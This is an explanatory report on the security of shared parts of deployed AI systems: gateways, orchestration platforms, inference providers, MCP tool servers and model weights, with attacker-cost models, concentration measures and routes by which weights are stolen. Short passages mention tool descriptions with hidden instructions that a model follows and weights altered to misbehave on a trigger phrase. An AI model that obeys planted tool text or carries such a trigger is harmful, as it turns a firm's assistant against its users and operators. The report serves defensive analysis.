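# Attack surfaces of shared components in deployed AI systems: weights, plugins and orchestration layers

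## The shared parts of a deployed AI system and why attackers choose them

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software and services that put it to use, such as the support assistant on a shop's website or the coding tool on a programmer's laptop. Few organisations build every part themselves. A typical firm rents the model from one company, runs it on another company's machines, connects it to its own data with free software that many other firms have also installed, and may send all its traffic through a broker. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter it, take something out of it or change it. Systems that contain the same part share some of their attack surface, so one successful attack on that part can reach all of them. The attack's blast radius is the extent of the systems and data it reaches.

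Researchers treat these parts as a supply chain. In *SoK*, a review of AI in power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) list model weights, orchestration libraries, inference services and update channels alongside hardware and cloud providers. They warn that a compromise of that stack can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) study the companies behind the parts. They call a supplier upstream and its recipient downstream if what it supplies materially enables the recipient's AI work. They used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. The map is densest around the 36 model providers where the search began, and it misses private deals, so a small supplier of tools or routing software may matter more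 than the map suggests.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells a furniture shop's assistant that her table arrived with a broken leg and asks for a replacement. Her message first reaches the application (the web page and the server behind it), which the shop runs itself. The server holds customer accounts, chat histories and login sessions. No other firm uses it, so a break-in exposes only the shop's customers.

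The application passes the message to the orchestration layer, the software that assembles prompts, calls models and tools, and passes results between them. A prompt is the full text the model receives, and the customer's complaint is a small part of it. The orchestration layer adds the shop's standing instructions, the earlier messages, perhaps a passage from the returns policy, and a list of the available tools. It also needs the passwords and keys for whatever it calls. The shop may have written this software or installed an existing platform; Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, list Dify, LangFlow and Flowise among those in routine use. Firms that install the same platform each run their own copy and store their own secrets in it, but they all share its code and therefore its flaws. Yang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, add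 that individuals and small teams with little security expertise often run such software and often leave it open to outside networks, where a configuration file exposed by mistake can reveal the keys.

The next shared part is the gateway, a service that routes requests to several model providers and usually holds the keys for all of them. A key is a secret string that a provider uses to identify which paying account a request belongs to. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) names OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey as examples. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use a gateway to manage keys, reduce cost, switch to another model when one fails, and write their own code against a single interface.

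*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway handles a request. The gateway checks who is calling, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage for billing. The shop's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a new one to the provider. The prompt, the reply and every tool call are therefore readable on the gateway, and the shop cannot tell whether the reply it gets is the one the provider sent. A firm can run a gateway only for itself, but when one operator serves many clients, its machines handle the readable traffic of all of them.

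The gateway forwards the request to an inference server, which runs a trained model to produce outputs, using a program such as vLLM or Ollama. The model's developer, a cloud company, or an inference provider (a firm that runs models for other firms) may operate the server. Prompts and answers pass through these machines, and some are stored there alongside billing records, customers' datasets and the custom models they have trained. The inference provider Fireworks AI has more than 10,000 customers, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). Intruders who broke into it that autumn obtained, among much other data, transcripts of chats between users of the note-taking service Notion and its assistant, as UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports.

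The inference server stores the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. They contain nothing about the shop or its customers unless the shop has had the model trained on its own records. They are valuable because anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without asking the developer. Some developers keep their weights secret and let customers reach the model only through an interface. Others publish them, usually on a model hub, a public download site such as Hugging Face, so a furniture shop, a bank and a school may all use the same weights on three unrelated servers.

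Before replying to the customer, the model requests a call to a tool that looks up her order. The request goes back through the gateway to the orchestration layer, which passes it to a tool server. Tool servers are one kind of plugin, an add-on that gives a model access to outside data or actions. Many of them follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tool servers. Under MCP, as Yang and colleagues explain, each server lists its tools with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs. The model treats the description as trusted text, so a change of wording can change what the model does. The tool server also keeps the credentials for the systems it accesses, such as the order database or a mailbox. The shop may run this server itself, or a software vendor may run one for all of its customers. In either case, the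 server may run code that a stranger published.

The order record goes back to the orchestration layer, which adds it to the original prompt and sends the combined text through the gateway to the inference server again. The model produces a sentence for the customer only after this second pass. Answering her one question has sent text through the gateway four times, twice in each direction.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

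Security specialists classify the damage an attacker can do along this path by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that it works when its users need it. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) add accountability to these three because they hold that systems which act with little supervision must leave a record people can audit.

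| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An intruder copies a model that its developer keeps secret | Someone alters the file so that the model misbehaves on a certain phrase | An intruder deletes the files, and the service has no model to run |
| Plugins | An outsider reads a mailbox through an email connector | A tool's description contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them | The tool server fails, and the assistant cannot look up orders |
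| Orchestration | A leaked configuration file exposes the keys | Altered code rewrites a tool call before it runs | A gateway outage cuts the firm off from every model behind it |

Real incidents often compromise one property but not another. When attackers compromised Drift, a sales tool that many companies had connected to their own systems, the software company Elastic found that they might have gained read-only access to one of its email accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models. For people who download those models, the second finding was the important one. A breach of one property can also lead to a breach of another. Elastic's exposed inbox contained a few messages with credentials that might still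 have worked, and a thief who reads a password can then change whatever it protects. Altered code can compromise all three properties at once. A compromised gateway library, as LiteLLM was for a time, can put an attacker's code into the path of every request.

### What an attack is worth

How weakly a part is defended does not settle whether anyone will attack it. A simple model compares what the attacker can expect to win with what the attack costs:

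expected gain = chance of success × value reached − cost

Most internet users neglect some precaution, yet most appear to get through a given year unharmed, which a list of weaknesses cannot explain. The model in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, can explain it, because it assumes that an attack on a large population must be profitable on average, not just occasionally. Knowing the name of someone's dog may open the odd bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts would yield.

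*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who can try more than once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability s and costs c, and success is worth G, then y attempts bring an expected net gain of G × (1 − (1 − s)^y) − c × y. A further attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so its expected return shrinks while its cost stays the same, and eventually it is better for the attacker to stop. If s × G is smaller than c, even the first attempt is not worth making.

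In an invented example, a thousand firms each hold data and keys worth $20,000 to a thief. Attacking one firm costs $1,500 and works one time in ten, so the expected gain is 0.1 × $20,000 − $1,500 = $500. Attacking all thousand costs $1.5 million, for an expected gain of $500,000. Now suppose the same firms send their traffic through one gateway, and breaking into it gives access to the same data and keys. The gateway's operator has a proper security team, so an attack costs $150,000 and works only one time in twenty. The gateway is still the more attractive target, because the expected gain is 0.05 × $20 million − $150,000 = $850,000, for a tenth of the outlay needed to attack every firm separately. To make an attack unprofitable, the gateway's operator has to push the thief's chance of success below 0.75 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for a single firm.

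For the firms as a group, the comparison is less one-sided. Separate attacks break into 100 firms on average, and the number is nearly always close to that. The attack on the gateway harms 50 on average, but it has a 95 per cent chance of harming none and a 5 per cent chance of harming a thousand.

These results assume that every firm holds the same value, that separate attacks succeed or fail independently, that the thief can sell a thousand firms' secrets at the same price per firm as one firm's, and that nobody pursues the thief. They also assume that the gateway gives access to everything worth stealing. That probably overstates the thief's gain, since a gateway usually carries keys and traffic but not the contents of each firm's databases. If it gives access to less than 65 per cent of the value, the thief does better to attack the firms one by one.

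The assumption about cost is even weaker. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that developing an exploit, a working method of using a flaw, has a large fixed cost, so mass attackers prefer to exploit only one flaw per software version. A large record of observed attacks supports this. Suppose the thousand firms run identical software, and $1,000 of the $1,500 goes on an exploit that the thief develops only once. The cost of attacking all of them drops to $501,000 and the expected gain rises to about $1.5 million, well above what the gateway offers. But in that case the firms are not really separate, because they share the software, even though no central operator runs it.

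How many users does a shared component need before it becomes the best target? Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two employees of the US Federal Reserve system writing in their own name, derive a threshold. Their attacker chooses between a component with K users and one ordinary target outside it. The shared component yields M for each user, while the ordinary target yields v however large K is. Write C and c for the costs of the two attacks, P for the penalty that the attacker expects from being identified and pursued, and λ for the weight that the attacker puts on doing harm. The shared component is the better choice once

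K > (C + P − c + λv) / (λM)

With the figures from the example, no penalty and λ = 1, M is 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000 and v is 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000, and the gateway overtakes any single firm at 151 users. A penalty that the thief values at $500,000 moves the point to 651. So stronger defences and credible pursuit can keep a shared component of moderate size off the list of best targets, at least for a thief who wants money. For an attacker with a very large λ and no fear of pursuit, the threshold falls towards v/M, which is two users here, and raising the cost hardly deters at all. Nagaraj and Lee have in mind states that prepare for later disruption. (RAND's five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, sort by means and not by motive.)

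They acknowledge that their parameters are illustrative. They argue that past incidents are a poor guide to an attack on a whole system, because most were the work of profit-seekers who prefer soft targets. This may well be right, but it means that very little evidence could count against their claim.

### Value in one object and many users on one supplier

An attack on a shared component can reach a lot of value for two different reasons, and the word "concentration" covers both. The first applies to weights, which hold a lot of value in one object. A newly trained model is worth stealing even before it has customers. A thief who copies the files gets all of that value, and although the developer keeps the original, nobody can recall the copy. Such objects attract patient, expensive attacks. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues more generally that when a few targets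 hold most of the value, attacks tailored to a single target are profitable only against those few, and attackers ignore the rest.

A gateway or an inference provider may own little that a thief wants, but its value as a target is the combined value of its customers, so it grows with each new one. An attacker can also reach all of them with one attack. Finding out people's dogs' names to break into their accounts takes separate work for each person, which protects most people from it. Besides stealing, whoever controls the gateway can alter or stop the replies to all of its customers.

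The difference matters for defence because spreading a component across several providers can help in one case and do harm in the other. If a thousand firms are split evenly among ten gateways, an attacker who compromises one gateway reaches a hundred firms instead of all thousand. If secret weights are placed with ten hosts, a thief can still get the full weights from any one of them and has ten places to try. The same component can also belong to either case, depending on the attack. Stealing a model's weights takes one valuable object from one owner, but tampering with those weights before a thousand firms download them attacks all of those firms through one supplier.

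A developer knows that its weights are valuable and where it keeps them, but shared dependence is harder to notice. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on the regulation of British finance, observes that when a sector builds many services on the same few outside models, it acquires a dependency that no single firm can see from its own position or remove with its own controls. The furniture shop may believe it has spread its risk by buying from three model providers, even though every request to them passes through the same gateway.

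## How concentration is measured

Whether the furniture shop has spread its risk depends on whether one counts its model providers or its gateways. Every concentration figure depends on a choice like this, and on whether shares are measured by customers, traffic, revenue, downloads or something else. The formulas are simple, and most of the disagreement between published figures comes from the inputs.

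### Summarising a list of shares

Suppose n suppliers serve a market, and write s₁, s₂ and so on for their shares, which add up to 1. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) equals 1 when one supplier has the whole market and 1/n when all n suppliers are the same size. Competition authorities multiply it by 10,000, so their 2,500 is 0.25 on this scale. The effective number of suppliers is 1/HHI, so an index of 0.25 describes a market as concentrated as one with four equal firms, however many firms it really has. Akimitsu (2026) credits this reading to Adelman in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on the supply chain from AI models back to mined minerals.

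HHI is also the expected fraction of customers reached by an attacker who picks one customer at random and breaks into that customer's supplier. The attacker hits supplier i with probability sᵢ and then reaches a fraction sᵢ of all customers, so the expected fraction is the sum of sᵢ × sᵢ. An attacker who picks a supplier at random reaches 1/n of the customers on average, however unequal the shares are. An attacker who targets the largest supplier reaches the largest share, which always lies between HHI and the square root of HHI. When HHI is 0.25, the largest supplier has between 25 and 50 per cent of the market.

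The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all the suppliers. It is the sum of the absolute differences in share between every ordered pair of suppliers, divided by 2n, where n is the number of suppliers. It is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one of many suppliers has nearly everything. The top-10% share is the fraction held by the largest tenth of suppliers. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that HHI depends mainly on the largest suppliers, while the Gini coefficient takes in every supplier equally. The three invented examples below show the difference by dividing a thousand firms among gateways.

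| Arrangement | HHI | Effective number | Gini | Top-10% share | Firms behind the largest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gateways with 100 firms each | 0.100 | 10.0 | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| One gateway with 550 firms, nine with 50 each | 0.325 | 3.1 | 0.45 | 55% | 550 |
| Ten gateways with 99 firms each, ten with 1 each | 0.098 | 10.2 | 0.49 | 20% | 99 |

The bottom row includes ten gateways run by hobbyists, each with one customer. They give this arrangement the highest Gini coefficient of the three, although a single break-in can reach at most 99 firms. HHI and the largest share are therefore the useful figures for estimating the damage from one compromise. The Gini coefficient and the top-10% share are useful to a defender with a limited inspection budget who wants to know how many customers a few well-chosen inspections would cover. In the bottom row, inspecting the largest half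 of the gateways covers 99 per cent of the firms.

### Position in a network

A list of shares describes only one layer at a time, but the layers are connected. An inference provider may supply a gateway, which supplies a software vendor, which supplies a shop, and a break-in at the provider can spread to the others. To trace these connections, researchers draw a graph in which each node is an organisation or software package and each edge runs from a supplier to a recipient. They then use several measures to describe each node's position.

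| Measure | Definition | Security question |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of direct ties | How many organisations deal with it directly and need a warning after a break-in? |
| Descendants | Number of nodes reachable by following edges downstream, often within a fixed number of steps | How many could the damage reach through intermediaries? |
| Betweenness | Share of the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it | Where do otherwise separate groups meet, so that one checkpoint (or one intruder) covers both? |
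| PageRank | Share of time that a random walker along the edges spends there | Where do supplies from well-connected organisations collect? |

PageRank scores each node by how often a random walker visits it. At each step the walker follows an edge out of the current node or, occasionally, jumps to a random node. If edges run from supplier to customer, the walker tends to move downstream, so a high score marks an organisation that other well-connected organisations supply. The score therefore measures exposure to trouble that starts elsewhere. Finding where trouble could start requires reversing the edges first.

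Cen and colleagues computed all four measures for the companies on their map, counting descendants up to two steps away. When only ties in which one organisation supplies another are included, Google has the most direct ties (426), the highest betweenness and the most descendants (1,019), while OpenAI has the highest PageRank. Nvidia has almost as many descendants as Google (1,017) but only a third of OpenAI's PageRank score, which fits the downstream reading of PageRank.

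The choice of measure matters more further down the ranking. The inference provider Together AI has 78 direct ties, the model developer Cohere has 68 and the data company Databricks has 65, so the three look similar by degree. But Together AI has 877 descendants, against 408 for Cohere and 414 for Databricks. A regulator who ranked suppliers by degree alone would miss that Together AI's two-step reach is 86 per cent of Google's.

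A compromise at one organisation does not necessarily affect its descendants, though. In Cen and colleagues' example from the network, OpenAI supplies ByteDance with language models, and ByteDance licenses a recommendation algorithm to the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States. The joint venture therefore counts as OpenAI's descendant, but nothing suggests that the algorithm contains any of OpenAI's work or that a break-in at OpenAI would affect it. Each edge represents something passed from one organisation to another. A compromise spreads along two edges in a row only if what is supplied along the second depends on what was supplied along the first.

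They also looked for clusters, using a standard algorithm that groups organisations with many ties among themselves. About 55 per cent of the ties connect different clusters, so the network has few boundaries that might keep a failure within one cluster.

### What publicly reported ties can and cannot support

The shares in this work need some care to interpret because they depend on how Cen and colleagues collected the data. They began with 36 model providers, ranging from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to small firms such as LightOn and Numenta. For each provider and each month since November 2022, they searched Google for the provider's name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". They then used a language model to extract every pair of related organisations from the pages, along with the type and direction of the relationship. When they checked 50 of the extracted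 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field they compared, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified.

The concentration measure includes only established ties between companies and counts each pair once per month for each type of relationship. A company's share is its fraction of the ties counted.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Top-10% share | HHI | Effective number |
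|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Supply of any kind | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Ties that concern AI models involve 1,204 companies, but they are as concentrated as if 27.6 companies held equal shares. Compute and hardware is more concentrated on every measure. The measures give different results for data, which has the lowest Gini coefficient in the table but a higher HHI than the network as a whole.

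These shares reflect publicity more than business. A tie that carries a billion requests a day counts the same as a pilot project, and a relationship gains weight every month it stays in the news. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, with investment reported in 48 of them, partnership in 47 and supply in 39, so this pair alone accounts for at least 134 ties in the full network. A contract mentioned in a single press release counts once. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would raise the measured concentration, and the size of the increase can be estimated for hardware. Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which models run. That share alone gives an HHI of at least 0.74 for accelerators, more than thirteen times the 0.054 in the table.

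Part of the gap arises because the table covers a broader field than accelerators and counts buyers as well as sellers. Each tie links two companies, so if the shares add up to 1, no company's share can exceed one half. Even a monopolist with one tie to each of a thousand customers would score only a little over 0.25. These values are therefore not comparable with the thresholds that competition authorities use.

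The choice of the 36 starting names also affects the result. The researchers take an effective number of 27.6, below 36, as a sign both that the supply of models is concentrated and that their coverage is good. They may be right, but a search that starts from 36 names will mostly find ties involving those names, and it might produce an effective number near 36 even in a less concentrated industry. The search terms also limit what the map can show about security. Companies announce partnerships and investments, but programmers usually install free gateway libraries without any announcement, so the map is likely to miss the kind of dependence that LiteLLM's users had.

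Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising. They divide the period from December 2022 to June 2026 into three-month intervals and report that the Gini coefficient, the top-10% share and 1/HHI all trend roughly upward over the whole period, despite an early fall in the first two. The rises in the Gini coefficient and the top-10% share support their conclusion, but a rise in 1/HHI contradicts it, because it means that HHI is falling. Either "1/HHI" is a slip for HHI, or the measures indicate opposite changes in concentration, which happens easily while a network grows. In the gateway table, for example, the Gini coefficient, the top-10% share and the effective number all rise between the top and bottom rows, although the largest gateway loses a customer. In the second case, the industry has gained many small companies while its leaders' share of the ties has shrunk. Inequality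 has increased, but a break-in at a leading company would reach a smaller part of the network than before.

### Remote tool servers

In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) measured tool servers directly by trying to connect to 179 MCP servers that their operators offer over the internet. The sample included all 29 remote servers in the protocol's official registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial site that lists and hosts such servers: the 50 most used, 50 starting at rank 201 and 50 starting at rank 1,001. Only 76 responded, 20 from the official registry and 56 from Smithery. The other 103 timed out or returned errors.

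For each server that answered, Sohail looked up which network operator its internet address belonged to. Cloudflare had 65 of the 76. Google, Amazon and one smaller network had three each, and Microsoft and another network had one each. The index is therefore

HHI = (65² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) / 76² = 4,254 / 5,776 ≈ 0.736

and the effective number is 1.4. This looks like near-total dependence on one company, but the result owes a great deal to the sample. All 56 Smithery servers sit under one web domain that Smithery runs. If they all use Cloudflare's network, then 9 of the 20 official-registry servers do, and the index for those 20 alone is

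HHI = (9² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) / 20² = 110 / 400 = 0.275

with an effective number of 3.6. (If some of the Smithery servers were elsewhere, more of the official ones would have to be behind Cloudflare, so 0.275 is the lowest value that the published counts allow.) For Smithery alone the index would be 1. By choosing how many servers to draw from each list, a researcher could obtain any figure in between. Sohail recognises the problem in the case of Smithery's share of hosting, and compares the two registries separately there, but still reports 0.736 as the headline index. A better figure would weight each server by how often people use it. In this one, an abandoned experiment that still answers counts as much as the busiest server on the list.

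It is also unclear what the 65 servers share. Many site owners place Cloudflare's network in front of their own machines, where it receives each request, filters it and passes it on. An address lookup finds Cloudflare whether the server's program runs on Cloudflare's machines or on a computer rented from Amazon. The index therefore measures concentration of the front end. This is the right layer for estimating how many servers would become unreachable during a Cloudflare outage, and it also matters for confidentiality where the front end decrypts the traffic. The index does not measure how many servers an intruder could reach after breaking into one of the machines behind the front end, because servers with the same front end may share nothing else and servers with different front ends may run in the same data centre.

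Sohail calls the market highly concentrated because 0.736 exceeds 0.25, the threshold in the 2010 US merger guidelines. According to Akimitsu, the 2023 version lowered the threshold to 0.18, which corresponds to between five and six equal suppliers. Both 0.736 and 0.275 exceed both thresholds, so the label applies under either version. But officials use these thresholds to identify mergers that might harm competition, and they have no particular bearing on how far a break-in may spread.

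The same study found that concentration can improve security. Of the 56 servers on Smithery, 53 (94.6 per cent) required authentication and three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 others, ten required authentication, seven were open without it and three failed to connect. Excluding failed connections, all 53 Smithery servers required authentication, compared with 10 of the 17 others. The likely reason is that Smithery runs a login system in front of every server it hosts, so its customers get authentication without setting it up. Sohail adds that security-minded developers may also be more likely to choose Smithery, and that a survey taken at a single time cannot separate the two explanations.

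Requiring a login keeps intruders out of a server, but it also stops outside researchers from listing the server's tools and checking their descriptions for hidden instructions. Because 63 of the 76 servers required a login, Sohail could scan only seven. All seven passed, but this is very weak evidence about the rest. A firm that already has an account can inspect the tools before connecting them to anything important, though operators can change them afterwards without notice. Sohail suggests that operators could publish signed versions of their tool descriptions in a public log, so that outsiders could check them without logging in, but nobody has tested this. The date of the measurements is also uncertain, because the study gives it as June 2025 but cites a scanner from 2026.

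### Counting software dependencies

None of these figures covers the code inside the servers. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), of KTH Royal Institute of Technology, estimated the amount of that code in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They assembled a reference stack of open-source projects that together could collect data, train a model and run it for customers. They listed the jobs such a stack must do and asked a language model to propose projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. This left 48 projects, with at least one for every job.

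The 48 projects declare 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, meaning software their developers deliberately included. Those packages depend on others, which have dependencies of their own. Software that enters a system indirectly in this way is called a transitive dependency, and following the chains to their end gave 11,508 packages. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on contain another 309 million, or almost four lines for every line in the projects.

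As an illustration, if each package independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of carrying malicious code at some point during a year, the chance that at least one of 4,664 packages did would be about 4.6 per cent. For 11,508 packages, it would be about 11 per cent. An organisation that examined only the packages it has declared would miss more than half of its exposure.

The count misses some dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus relied on package managers, the programs that fetch and install dependencies, so they left out what a project needs only while it runs, such as the operating system and chip drivers. For components in C and C++, they did not follow the chains beyond the first step. The count also overstates what most organisations run, since hardly any use all 48 projects. An organisation that rents its model needs none of the training software, and much of the remaining code never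 runs in any given installation. The count measures size rather than concentration, because a package counts once whether one project needs it or forty do. Finding the shared packages would require counting the projects that depend on each one, which is the descendant count applied to code. One clue to where they are is that the general-purpose layer that every other part relies on, which includes tools for packaging, deploying and monitoring programs, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines and most of the transitive dependencies.

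### Downloads and usage

Shares of actual use are harder to get, and the best long record covers open models. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to its complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Automated downloads still greatly inflated the counts for old models. The inference program vLLM, for example, downloads one small model from Meta every time its developers run their tests. The researchers therefore limited their main results to downloads of models less than a year old.

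By that measure, concentration fell and then began to rise again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Their share then shrank as thousands of individuals and online communities adapted image generators, and the share held by developers outside the top twenty grew from about 20 per cent to more than half. In 2025 the HHI and the Gini coefficient turned upward, mainly because of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

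Among models created in the last year of the data, the largest developer has 16.4 per cent of downloads and the top ten have 53.4 per cent. The published shares imply an HHI between 0.046 and 0.057, equivalent to roughly 18 to 22 developers of equal size. Measured by individual model, the same downloads are less concentrated. The most popular model has only 2.8 per cent, and the effective number of models is above 100. Measured by download site, the HHI is 1, because all the files came from Hugging Face. The model figure is relevant if somebody tampers with a single file, the developer figure if an intruder takes over a developer's account, and the site figure if an attacker compromises Hugging Face itself.

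The largest "developer" in that list, lmstudio-community, mostly converts other people's models into formats that run on ordinary computers. It and two similar groups account for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues point out that such downloads can validly be credited either to the group that repackaged the model or to the original developer. An estimate of tampering risk should credit the repackager, who has the opportunity to alter the file. A weakness that training left in the original model passes to every converted copy, so estimating how far it spreads requires crediting the original developer.

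The newest shares for models that people use through a provider come from the gateway OpenRouter, whose figures Akimitsu took for 20 July 2026. The largest provider had 19 per cent, no other reached 16, and the HHI was 0.115, for an effective number of 8.7 providers. The true index is slightly higher, because the calculation omits the squares of the smallest providers' shares. Cloud hosting, where the three largest companies have 63 per cent of revenue, has an HHI of 0.141. Both figures are below the American threshold of 0.18, and Akimitsu concludes that this end of the supply chain is the least concentrated.

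That conclusion is less certain for models than for cloud hosting. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to access in other ways. A company that buys directly from OpenAI or Google does not appear in them. The furniture shop's problem also recurs on a larger scale, because every request behind the reassuring 0.115 went through a single gateway.

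Concentration is much higher when models are grouped by country rather than by organisation. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. The index is about 0.05 by organisation and about 0.40 by country. The country grouping matters little for ordinary theft, but a great deal for the risk that a government might order its companies to cut off foreign customers.

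### Privileges, substitutes and shared flaws

Shares and positions leave out what a component is allowed to do. Cesarano and Monperrus describe systems that automatically build and release software and often hold credentials for package registries, model registries and the machines that serve customers. An intruder in such a system can add malicious code to a product, which the system will then sign as genuine. Such a system appears in a graph as one node with a few edges. A library that formats dates may have a hundred times as many users but offer an attacker much less if it runs without access to secrets. One could replace each component's share of customers with the share of value that an intruder could reach through it, as in the earlier comparison of attacking a gateway with attacking single firms. But this would require an inventory of who holds which keys, and none of the studies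 described here has one.

Concentration figures also omit how easily customers can replace a supplier that fails. Akimitsu argues that such a figure is informative only if the market's boundary is drawn where substitution becomes hard, and gives the metal gallium as an example. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep rise in its price hardly matters, but chips that need it cannot be made without it. An orchestration platform may likewise be unable to run without a cheap library deep in its code.

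The models a gateway offers are not fully interchangeable. Developers tune prompts to one model's behavior and design filters around how it refuses requests. If the system searches documents by meaning, its index works only with the model that produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no file declares these couplings and no tool enforces them, so after a switch the system may keep running but give worse answers. A customer in a market with an effective number of 8.7 may therefore have only one supplier that works for them on the day of an outage. Substitutes also help mainly with availability, since a firm that changes provider after a break-in can restore its service but cannot undo the theft of its transcripts.

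Finally, suppliers that the figures count separately can fail together if their products share a flaw. Many models on Hugging Face are adaptations of others. Developers also merge models, or train a small one to imitate a large one, and the result can inherit weaknesses from every parent. Crediting downloads to the original developer accounts for these relationships only where somebody has recorded them. Shared training data are also becoming harder to trace. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. A firm that divides its requests equally among three developers has an HHI of 0.33, but if all three models descend from the same original, the index is 1 for any flaw they inherited from it.

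## How model weights are stolen from the machines that hold them

A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights to steal a model that its developer keeps secret, and developers make many copies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, an expense that a thief who has the files avoids. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, but this is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the structure of the files may reveal it.

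### Where the copies are

During training, the weights sit in the memory of the accelerators that do the calculations. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the training program spreads it over many, and a single machine may hold only a slice. The program can read all the slices, and so can any outside code it imports, the engineers who can change the program, and the administrators of the cluster. If the developer rents the cluster, some of the cloud company's staff may also be able to read them.

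Training takes weeks or months, and machines fail along the way, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the current weights, to shared storage. A checkpoint combines the slices into a set of files that one person can copy. More people also have a reason to open it, because researchers test it, compare it with earlier versions and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). Storage administrators can copy the files too, though encryption makes the copy useless without the keys. Experts told RAND that a few people in operations or legal departments may have emergency access to every relevant key. Some of these people know little about technology, which makes them easier to trick.

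To put a model into service, the developer copies the finished weights to inference servers, which answer customers' requests. A popular model needs many complete copies, often in several data centres. On each server, the weights can be read by the inference program, the engineers who install it and anyone with administrator rights. The program loads the weights into the accelerator chip's memory, where they normally have to be unencrypted for the chip to use them. The driver, the software that controls the chip, can also access that memory. Other programs on the same machine should not be able to, but this separation sometimes fails. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program recover data that another had left in a graphics chip's memory. RAND notes that the data might include weights.

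Security teams are most likely to overlook copies of the weights in backups and forgotten files. RAND's examples are checkpoints left over from training and a researcher's temporary copy that nobody deleted. Anyone who can restore a backup can read it, and the access rules on the main copy may not apply. Attackers once obtained Uber's user data from database backups in an environment that the company protected less well than its main systems.

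A customer may insist on running the model on its own machines, which is called on-premises deployment. The customer's administrators then control the computers that hold that copy of the weights, so the developer depends on the customer's security as well as its own.

### Why serving a model exposes it more than storing it

A developer can keep a stored copy of the weights encrypted on a machine with no outside connection, and bring in the key only when an authorised person needs the file. A server that runs the model for users can't have most of these protections, because it needs the weights in a usable form at all hours and has to accept text from strangers. RAND identifies this need for constant availability as one of the main limits on how far a developer can isolate a model.

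Attackers can also exploit the software on the server. Researchers found a way, which they called ShellTorch, to run their own code on TorchServe, a program for serving models. An intruder who runs code inside such a program can read whatever the program can, including the weights. RAND considers AI infrastructure less secure than most software engineers are used to, because its developers work fast and include code that nobody has audited. The servers in a fleet usually run the same software and share its flaws, and a thief needs to get into only one of them.

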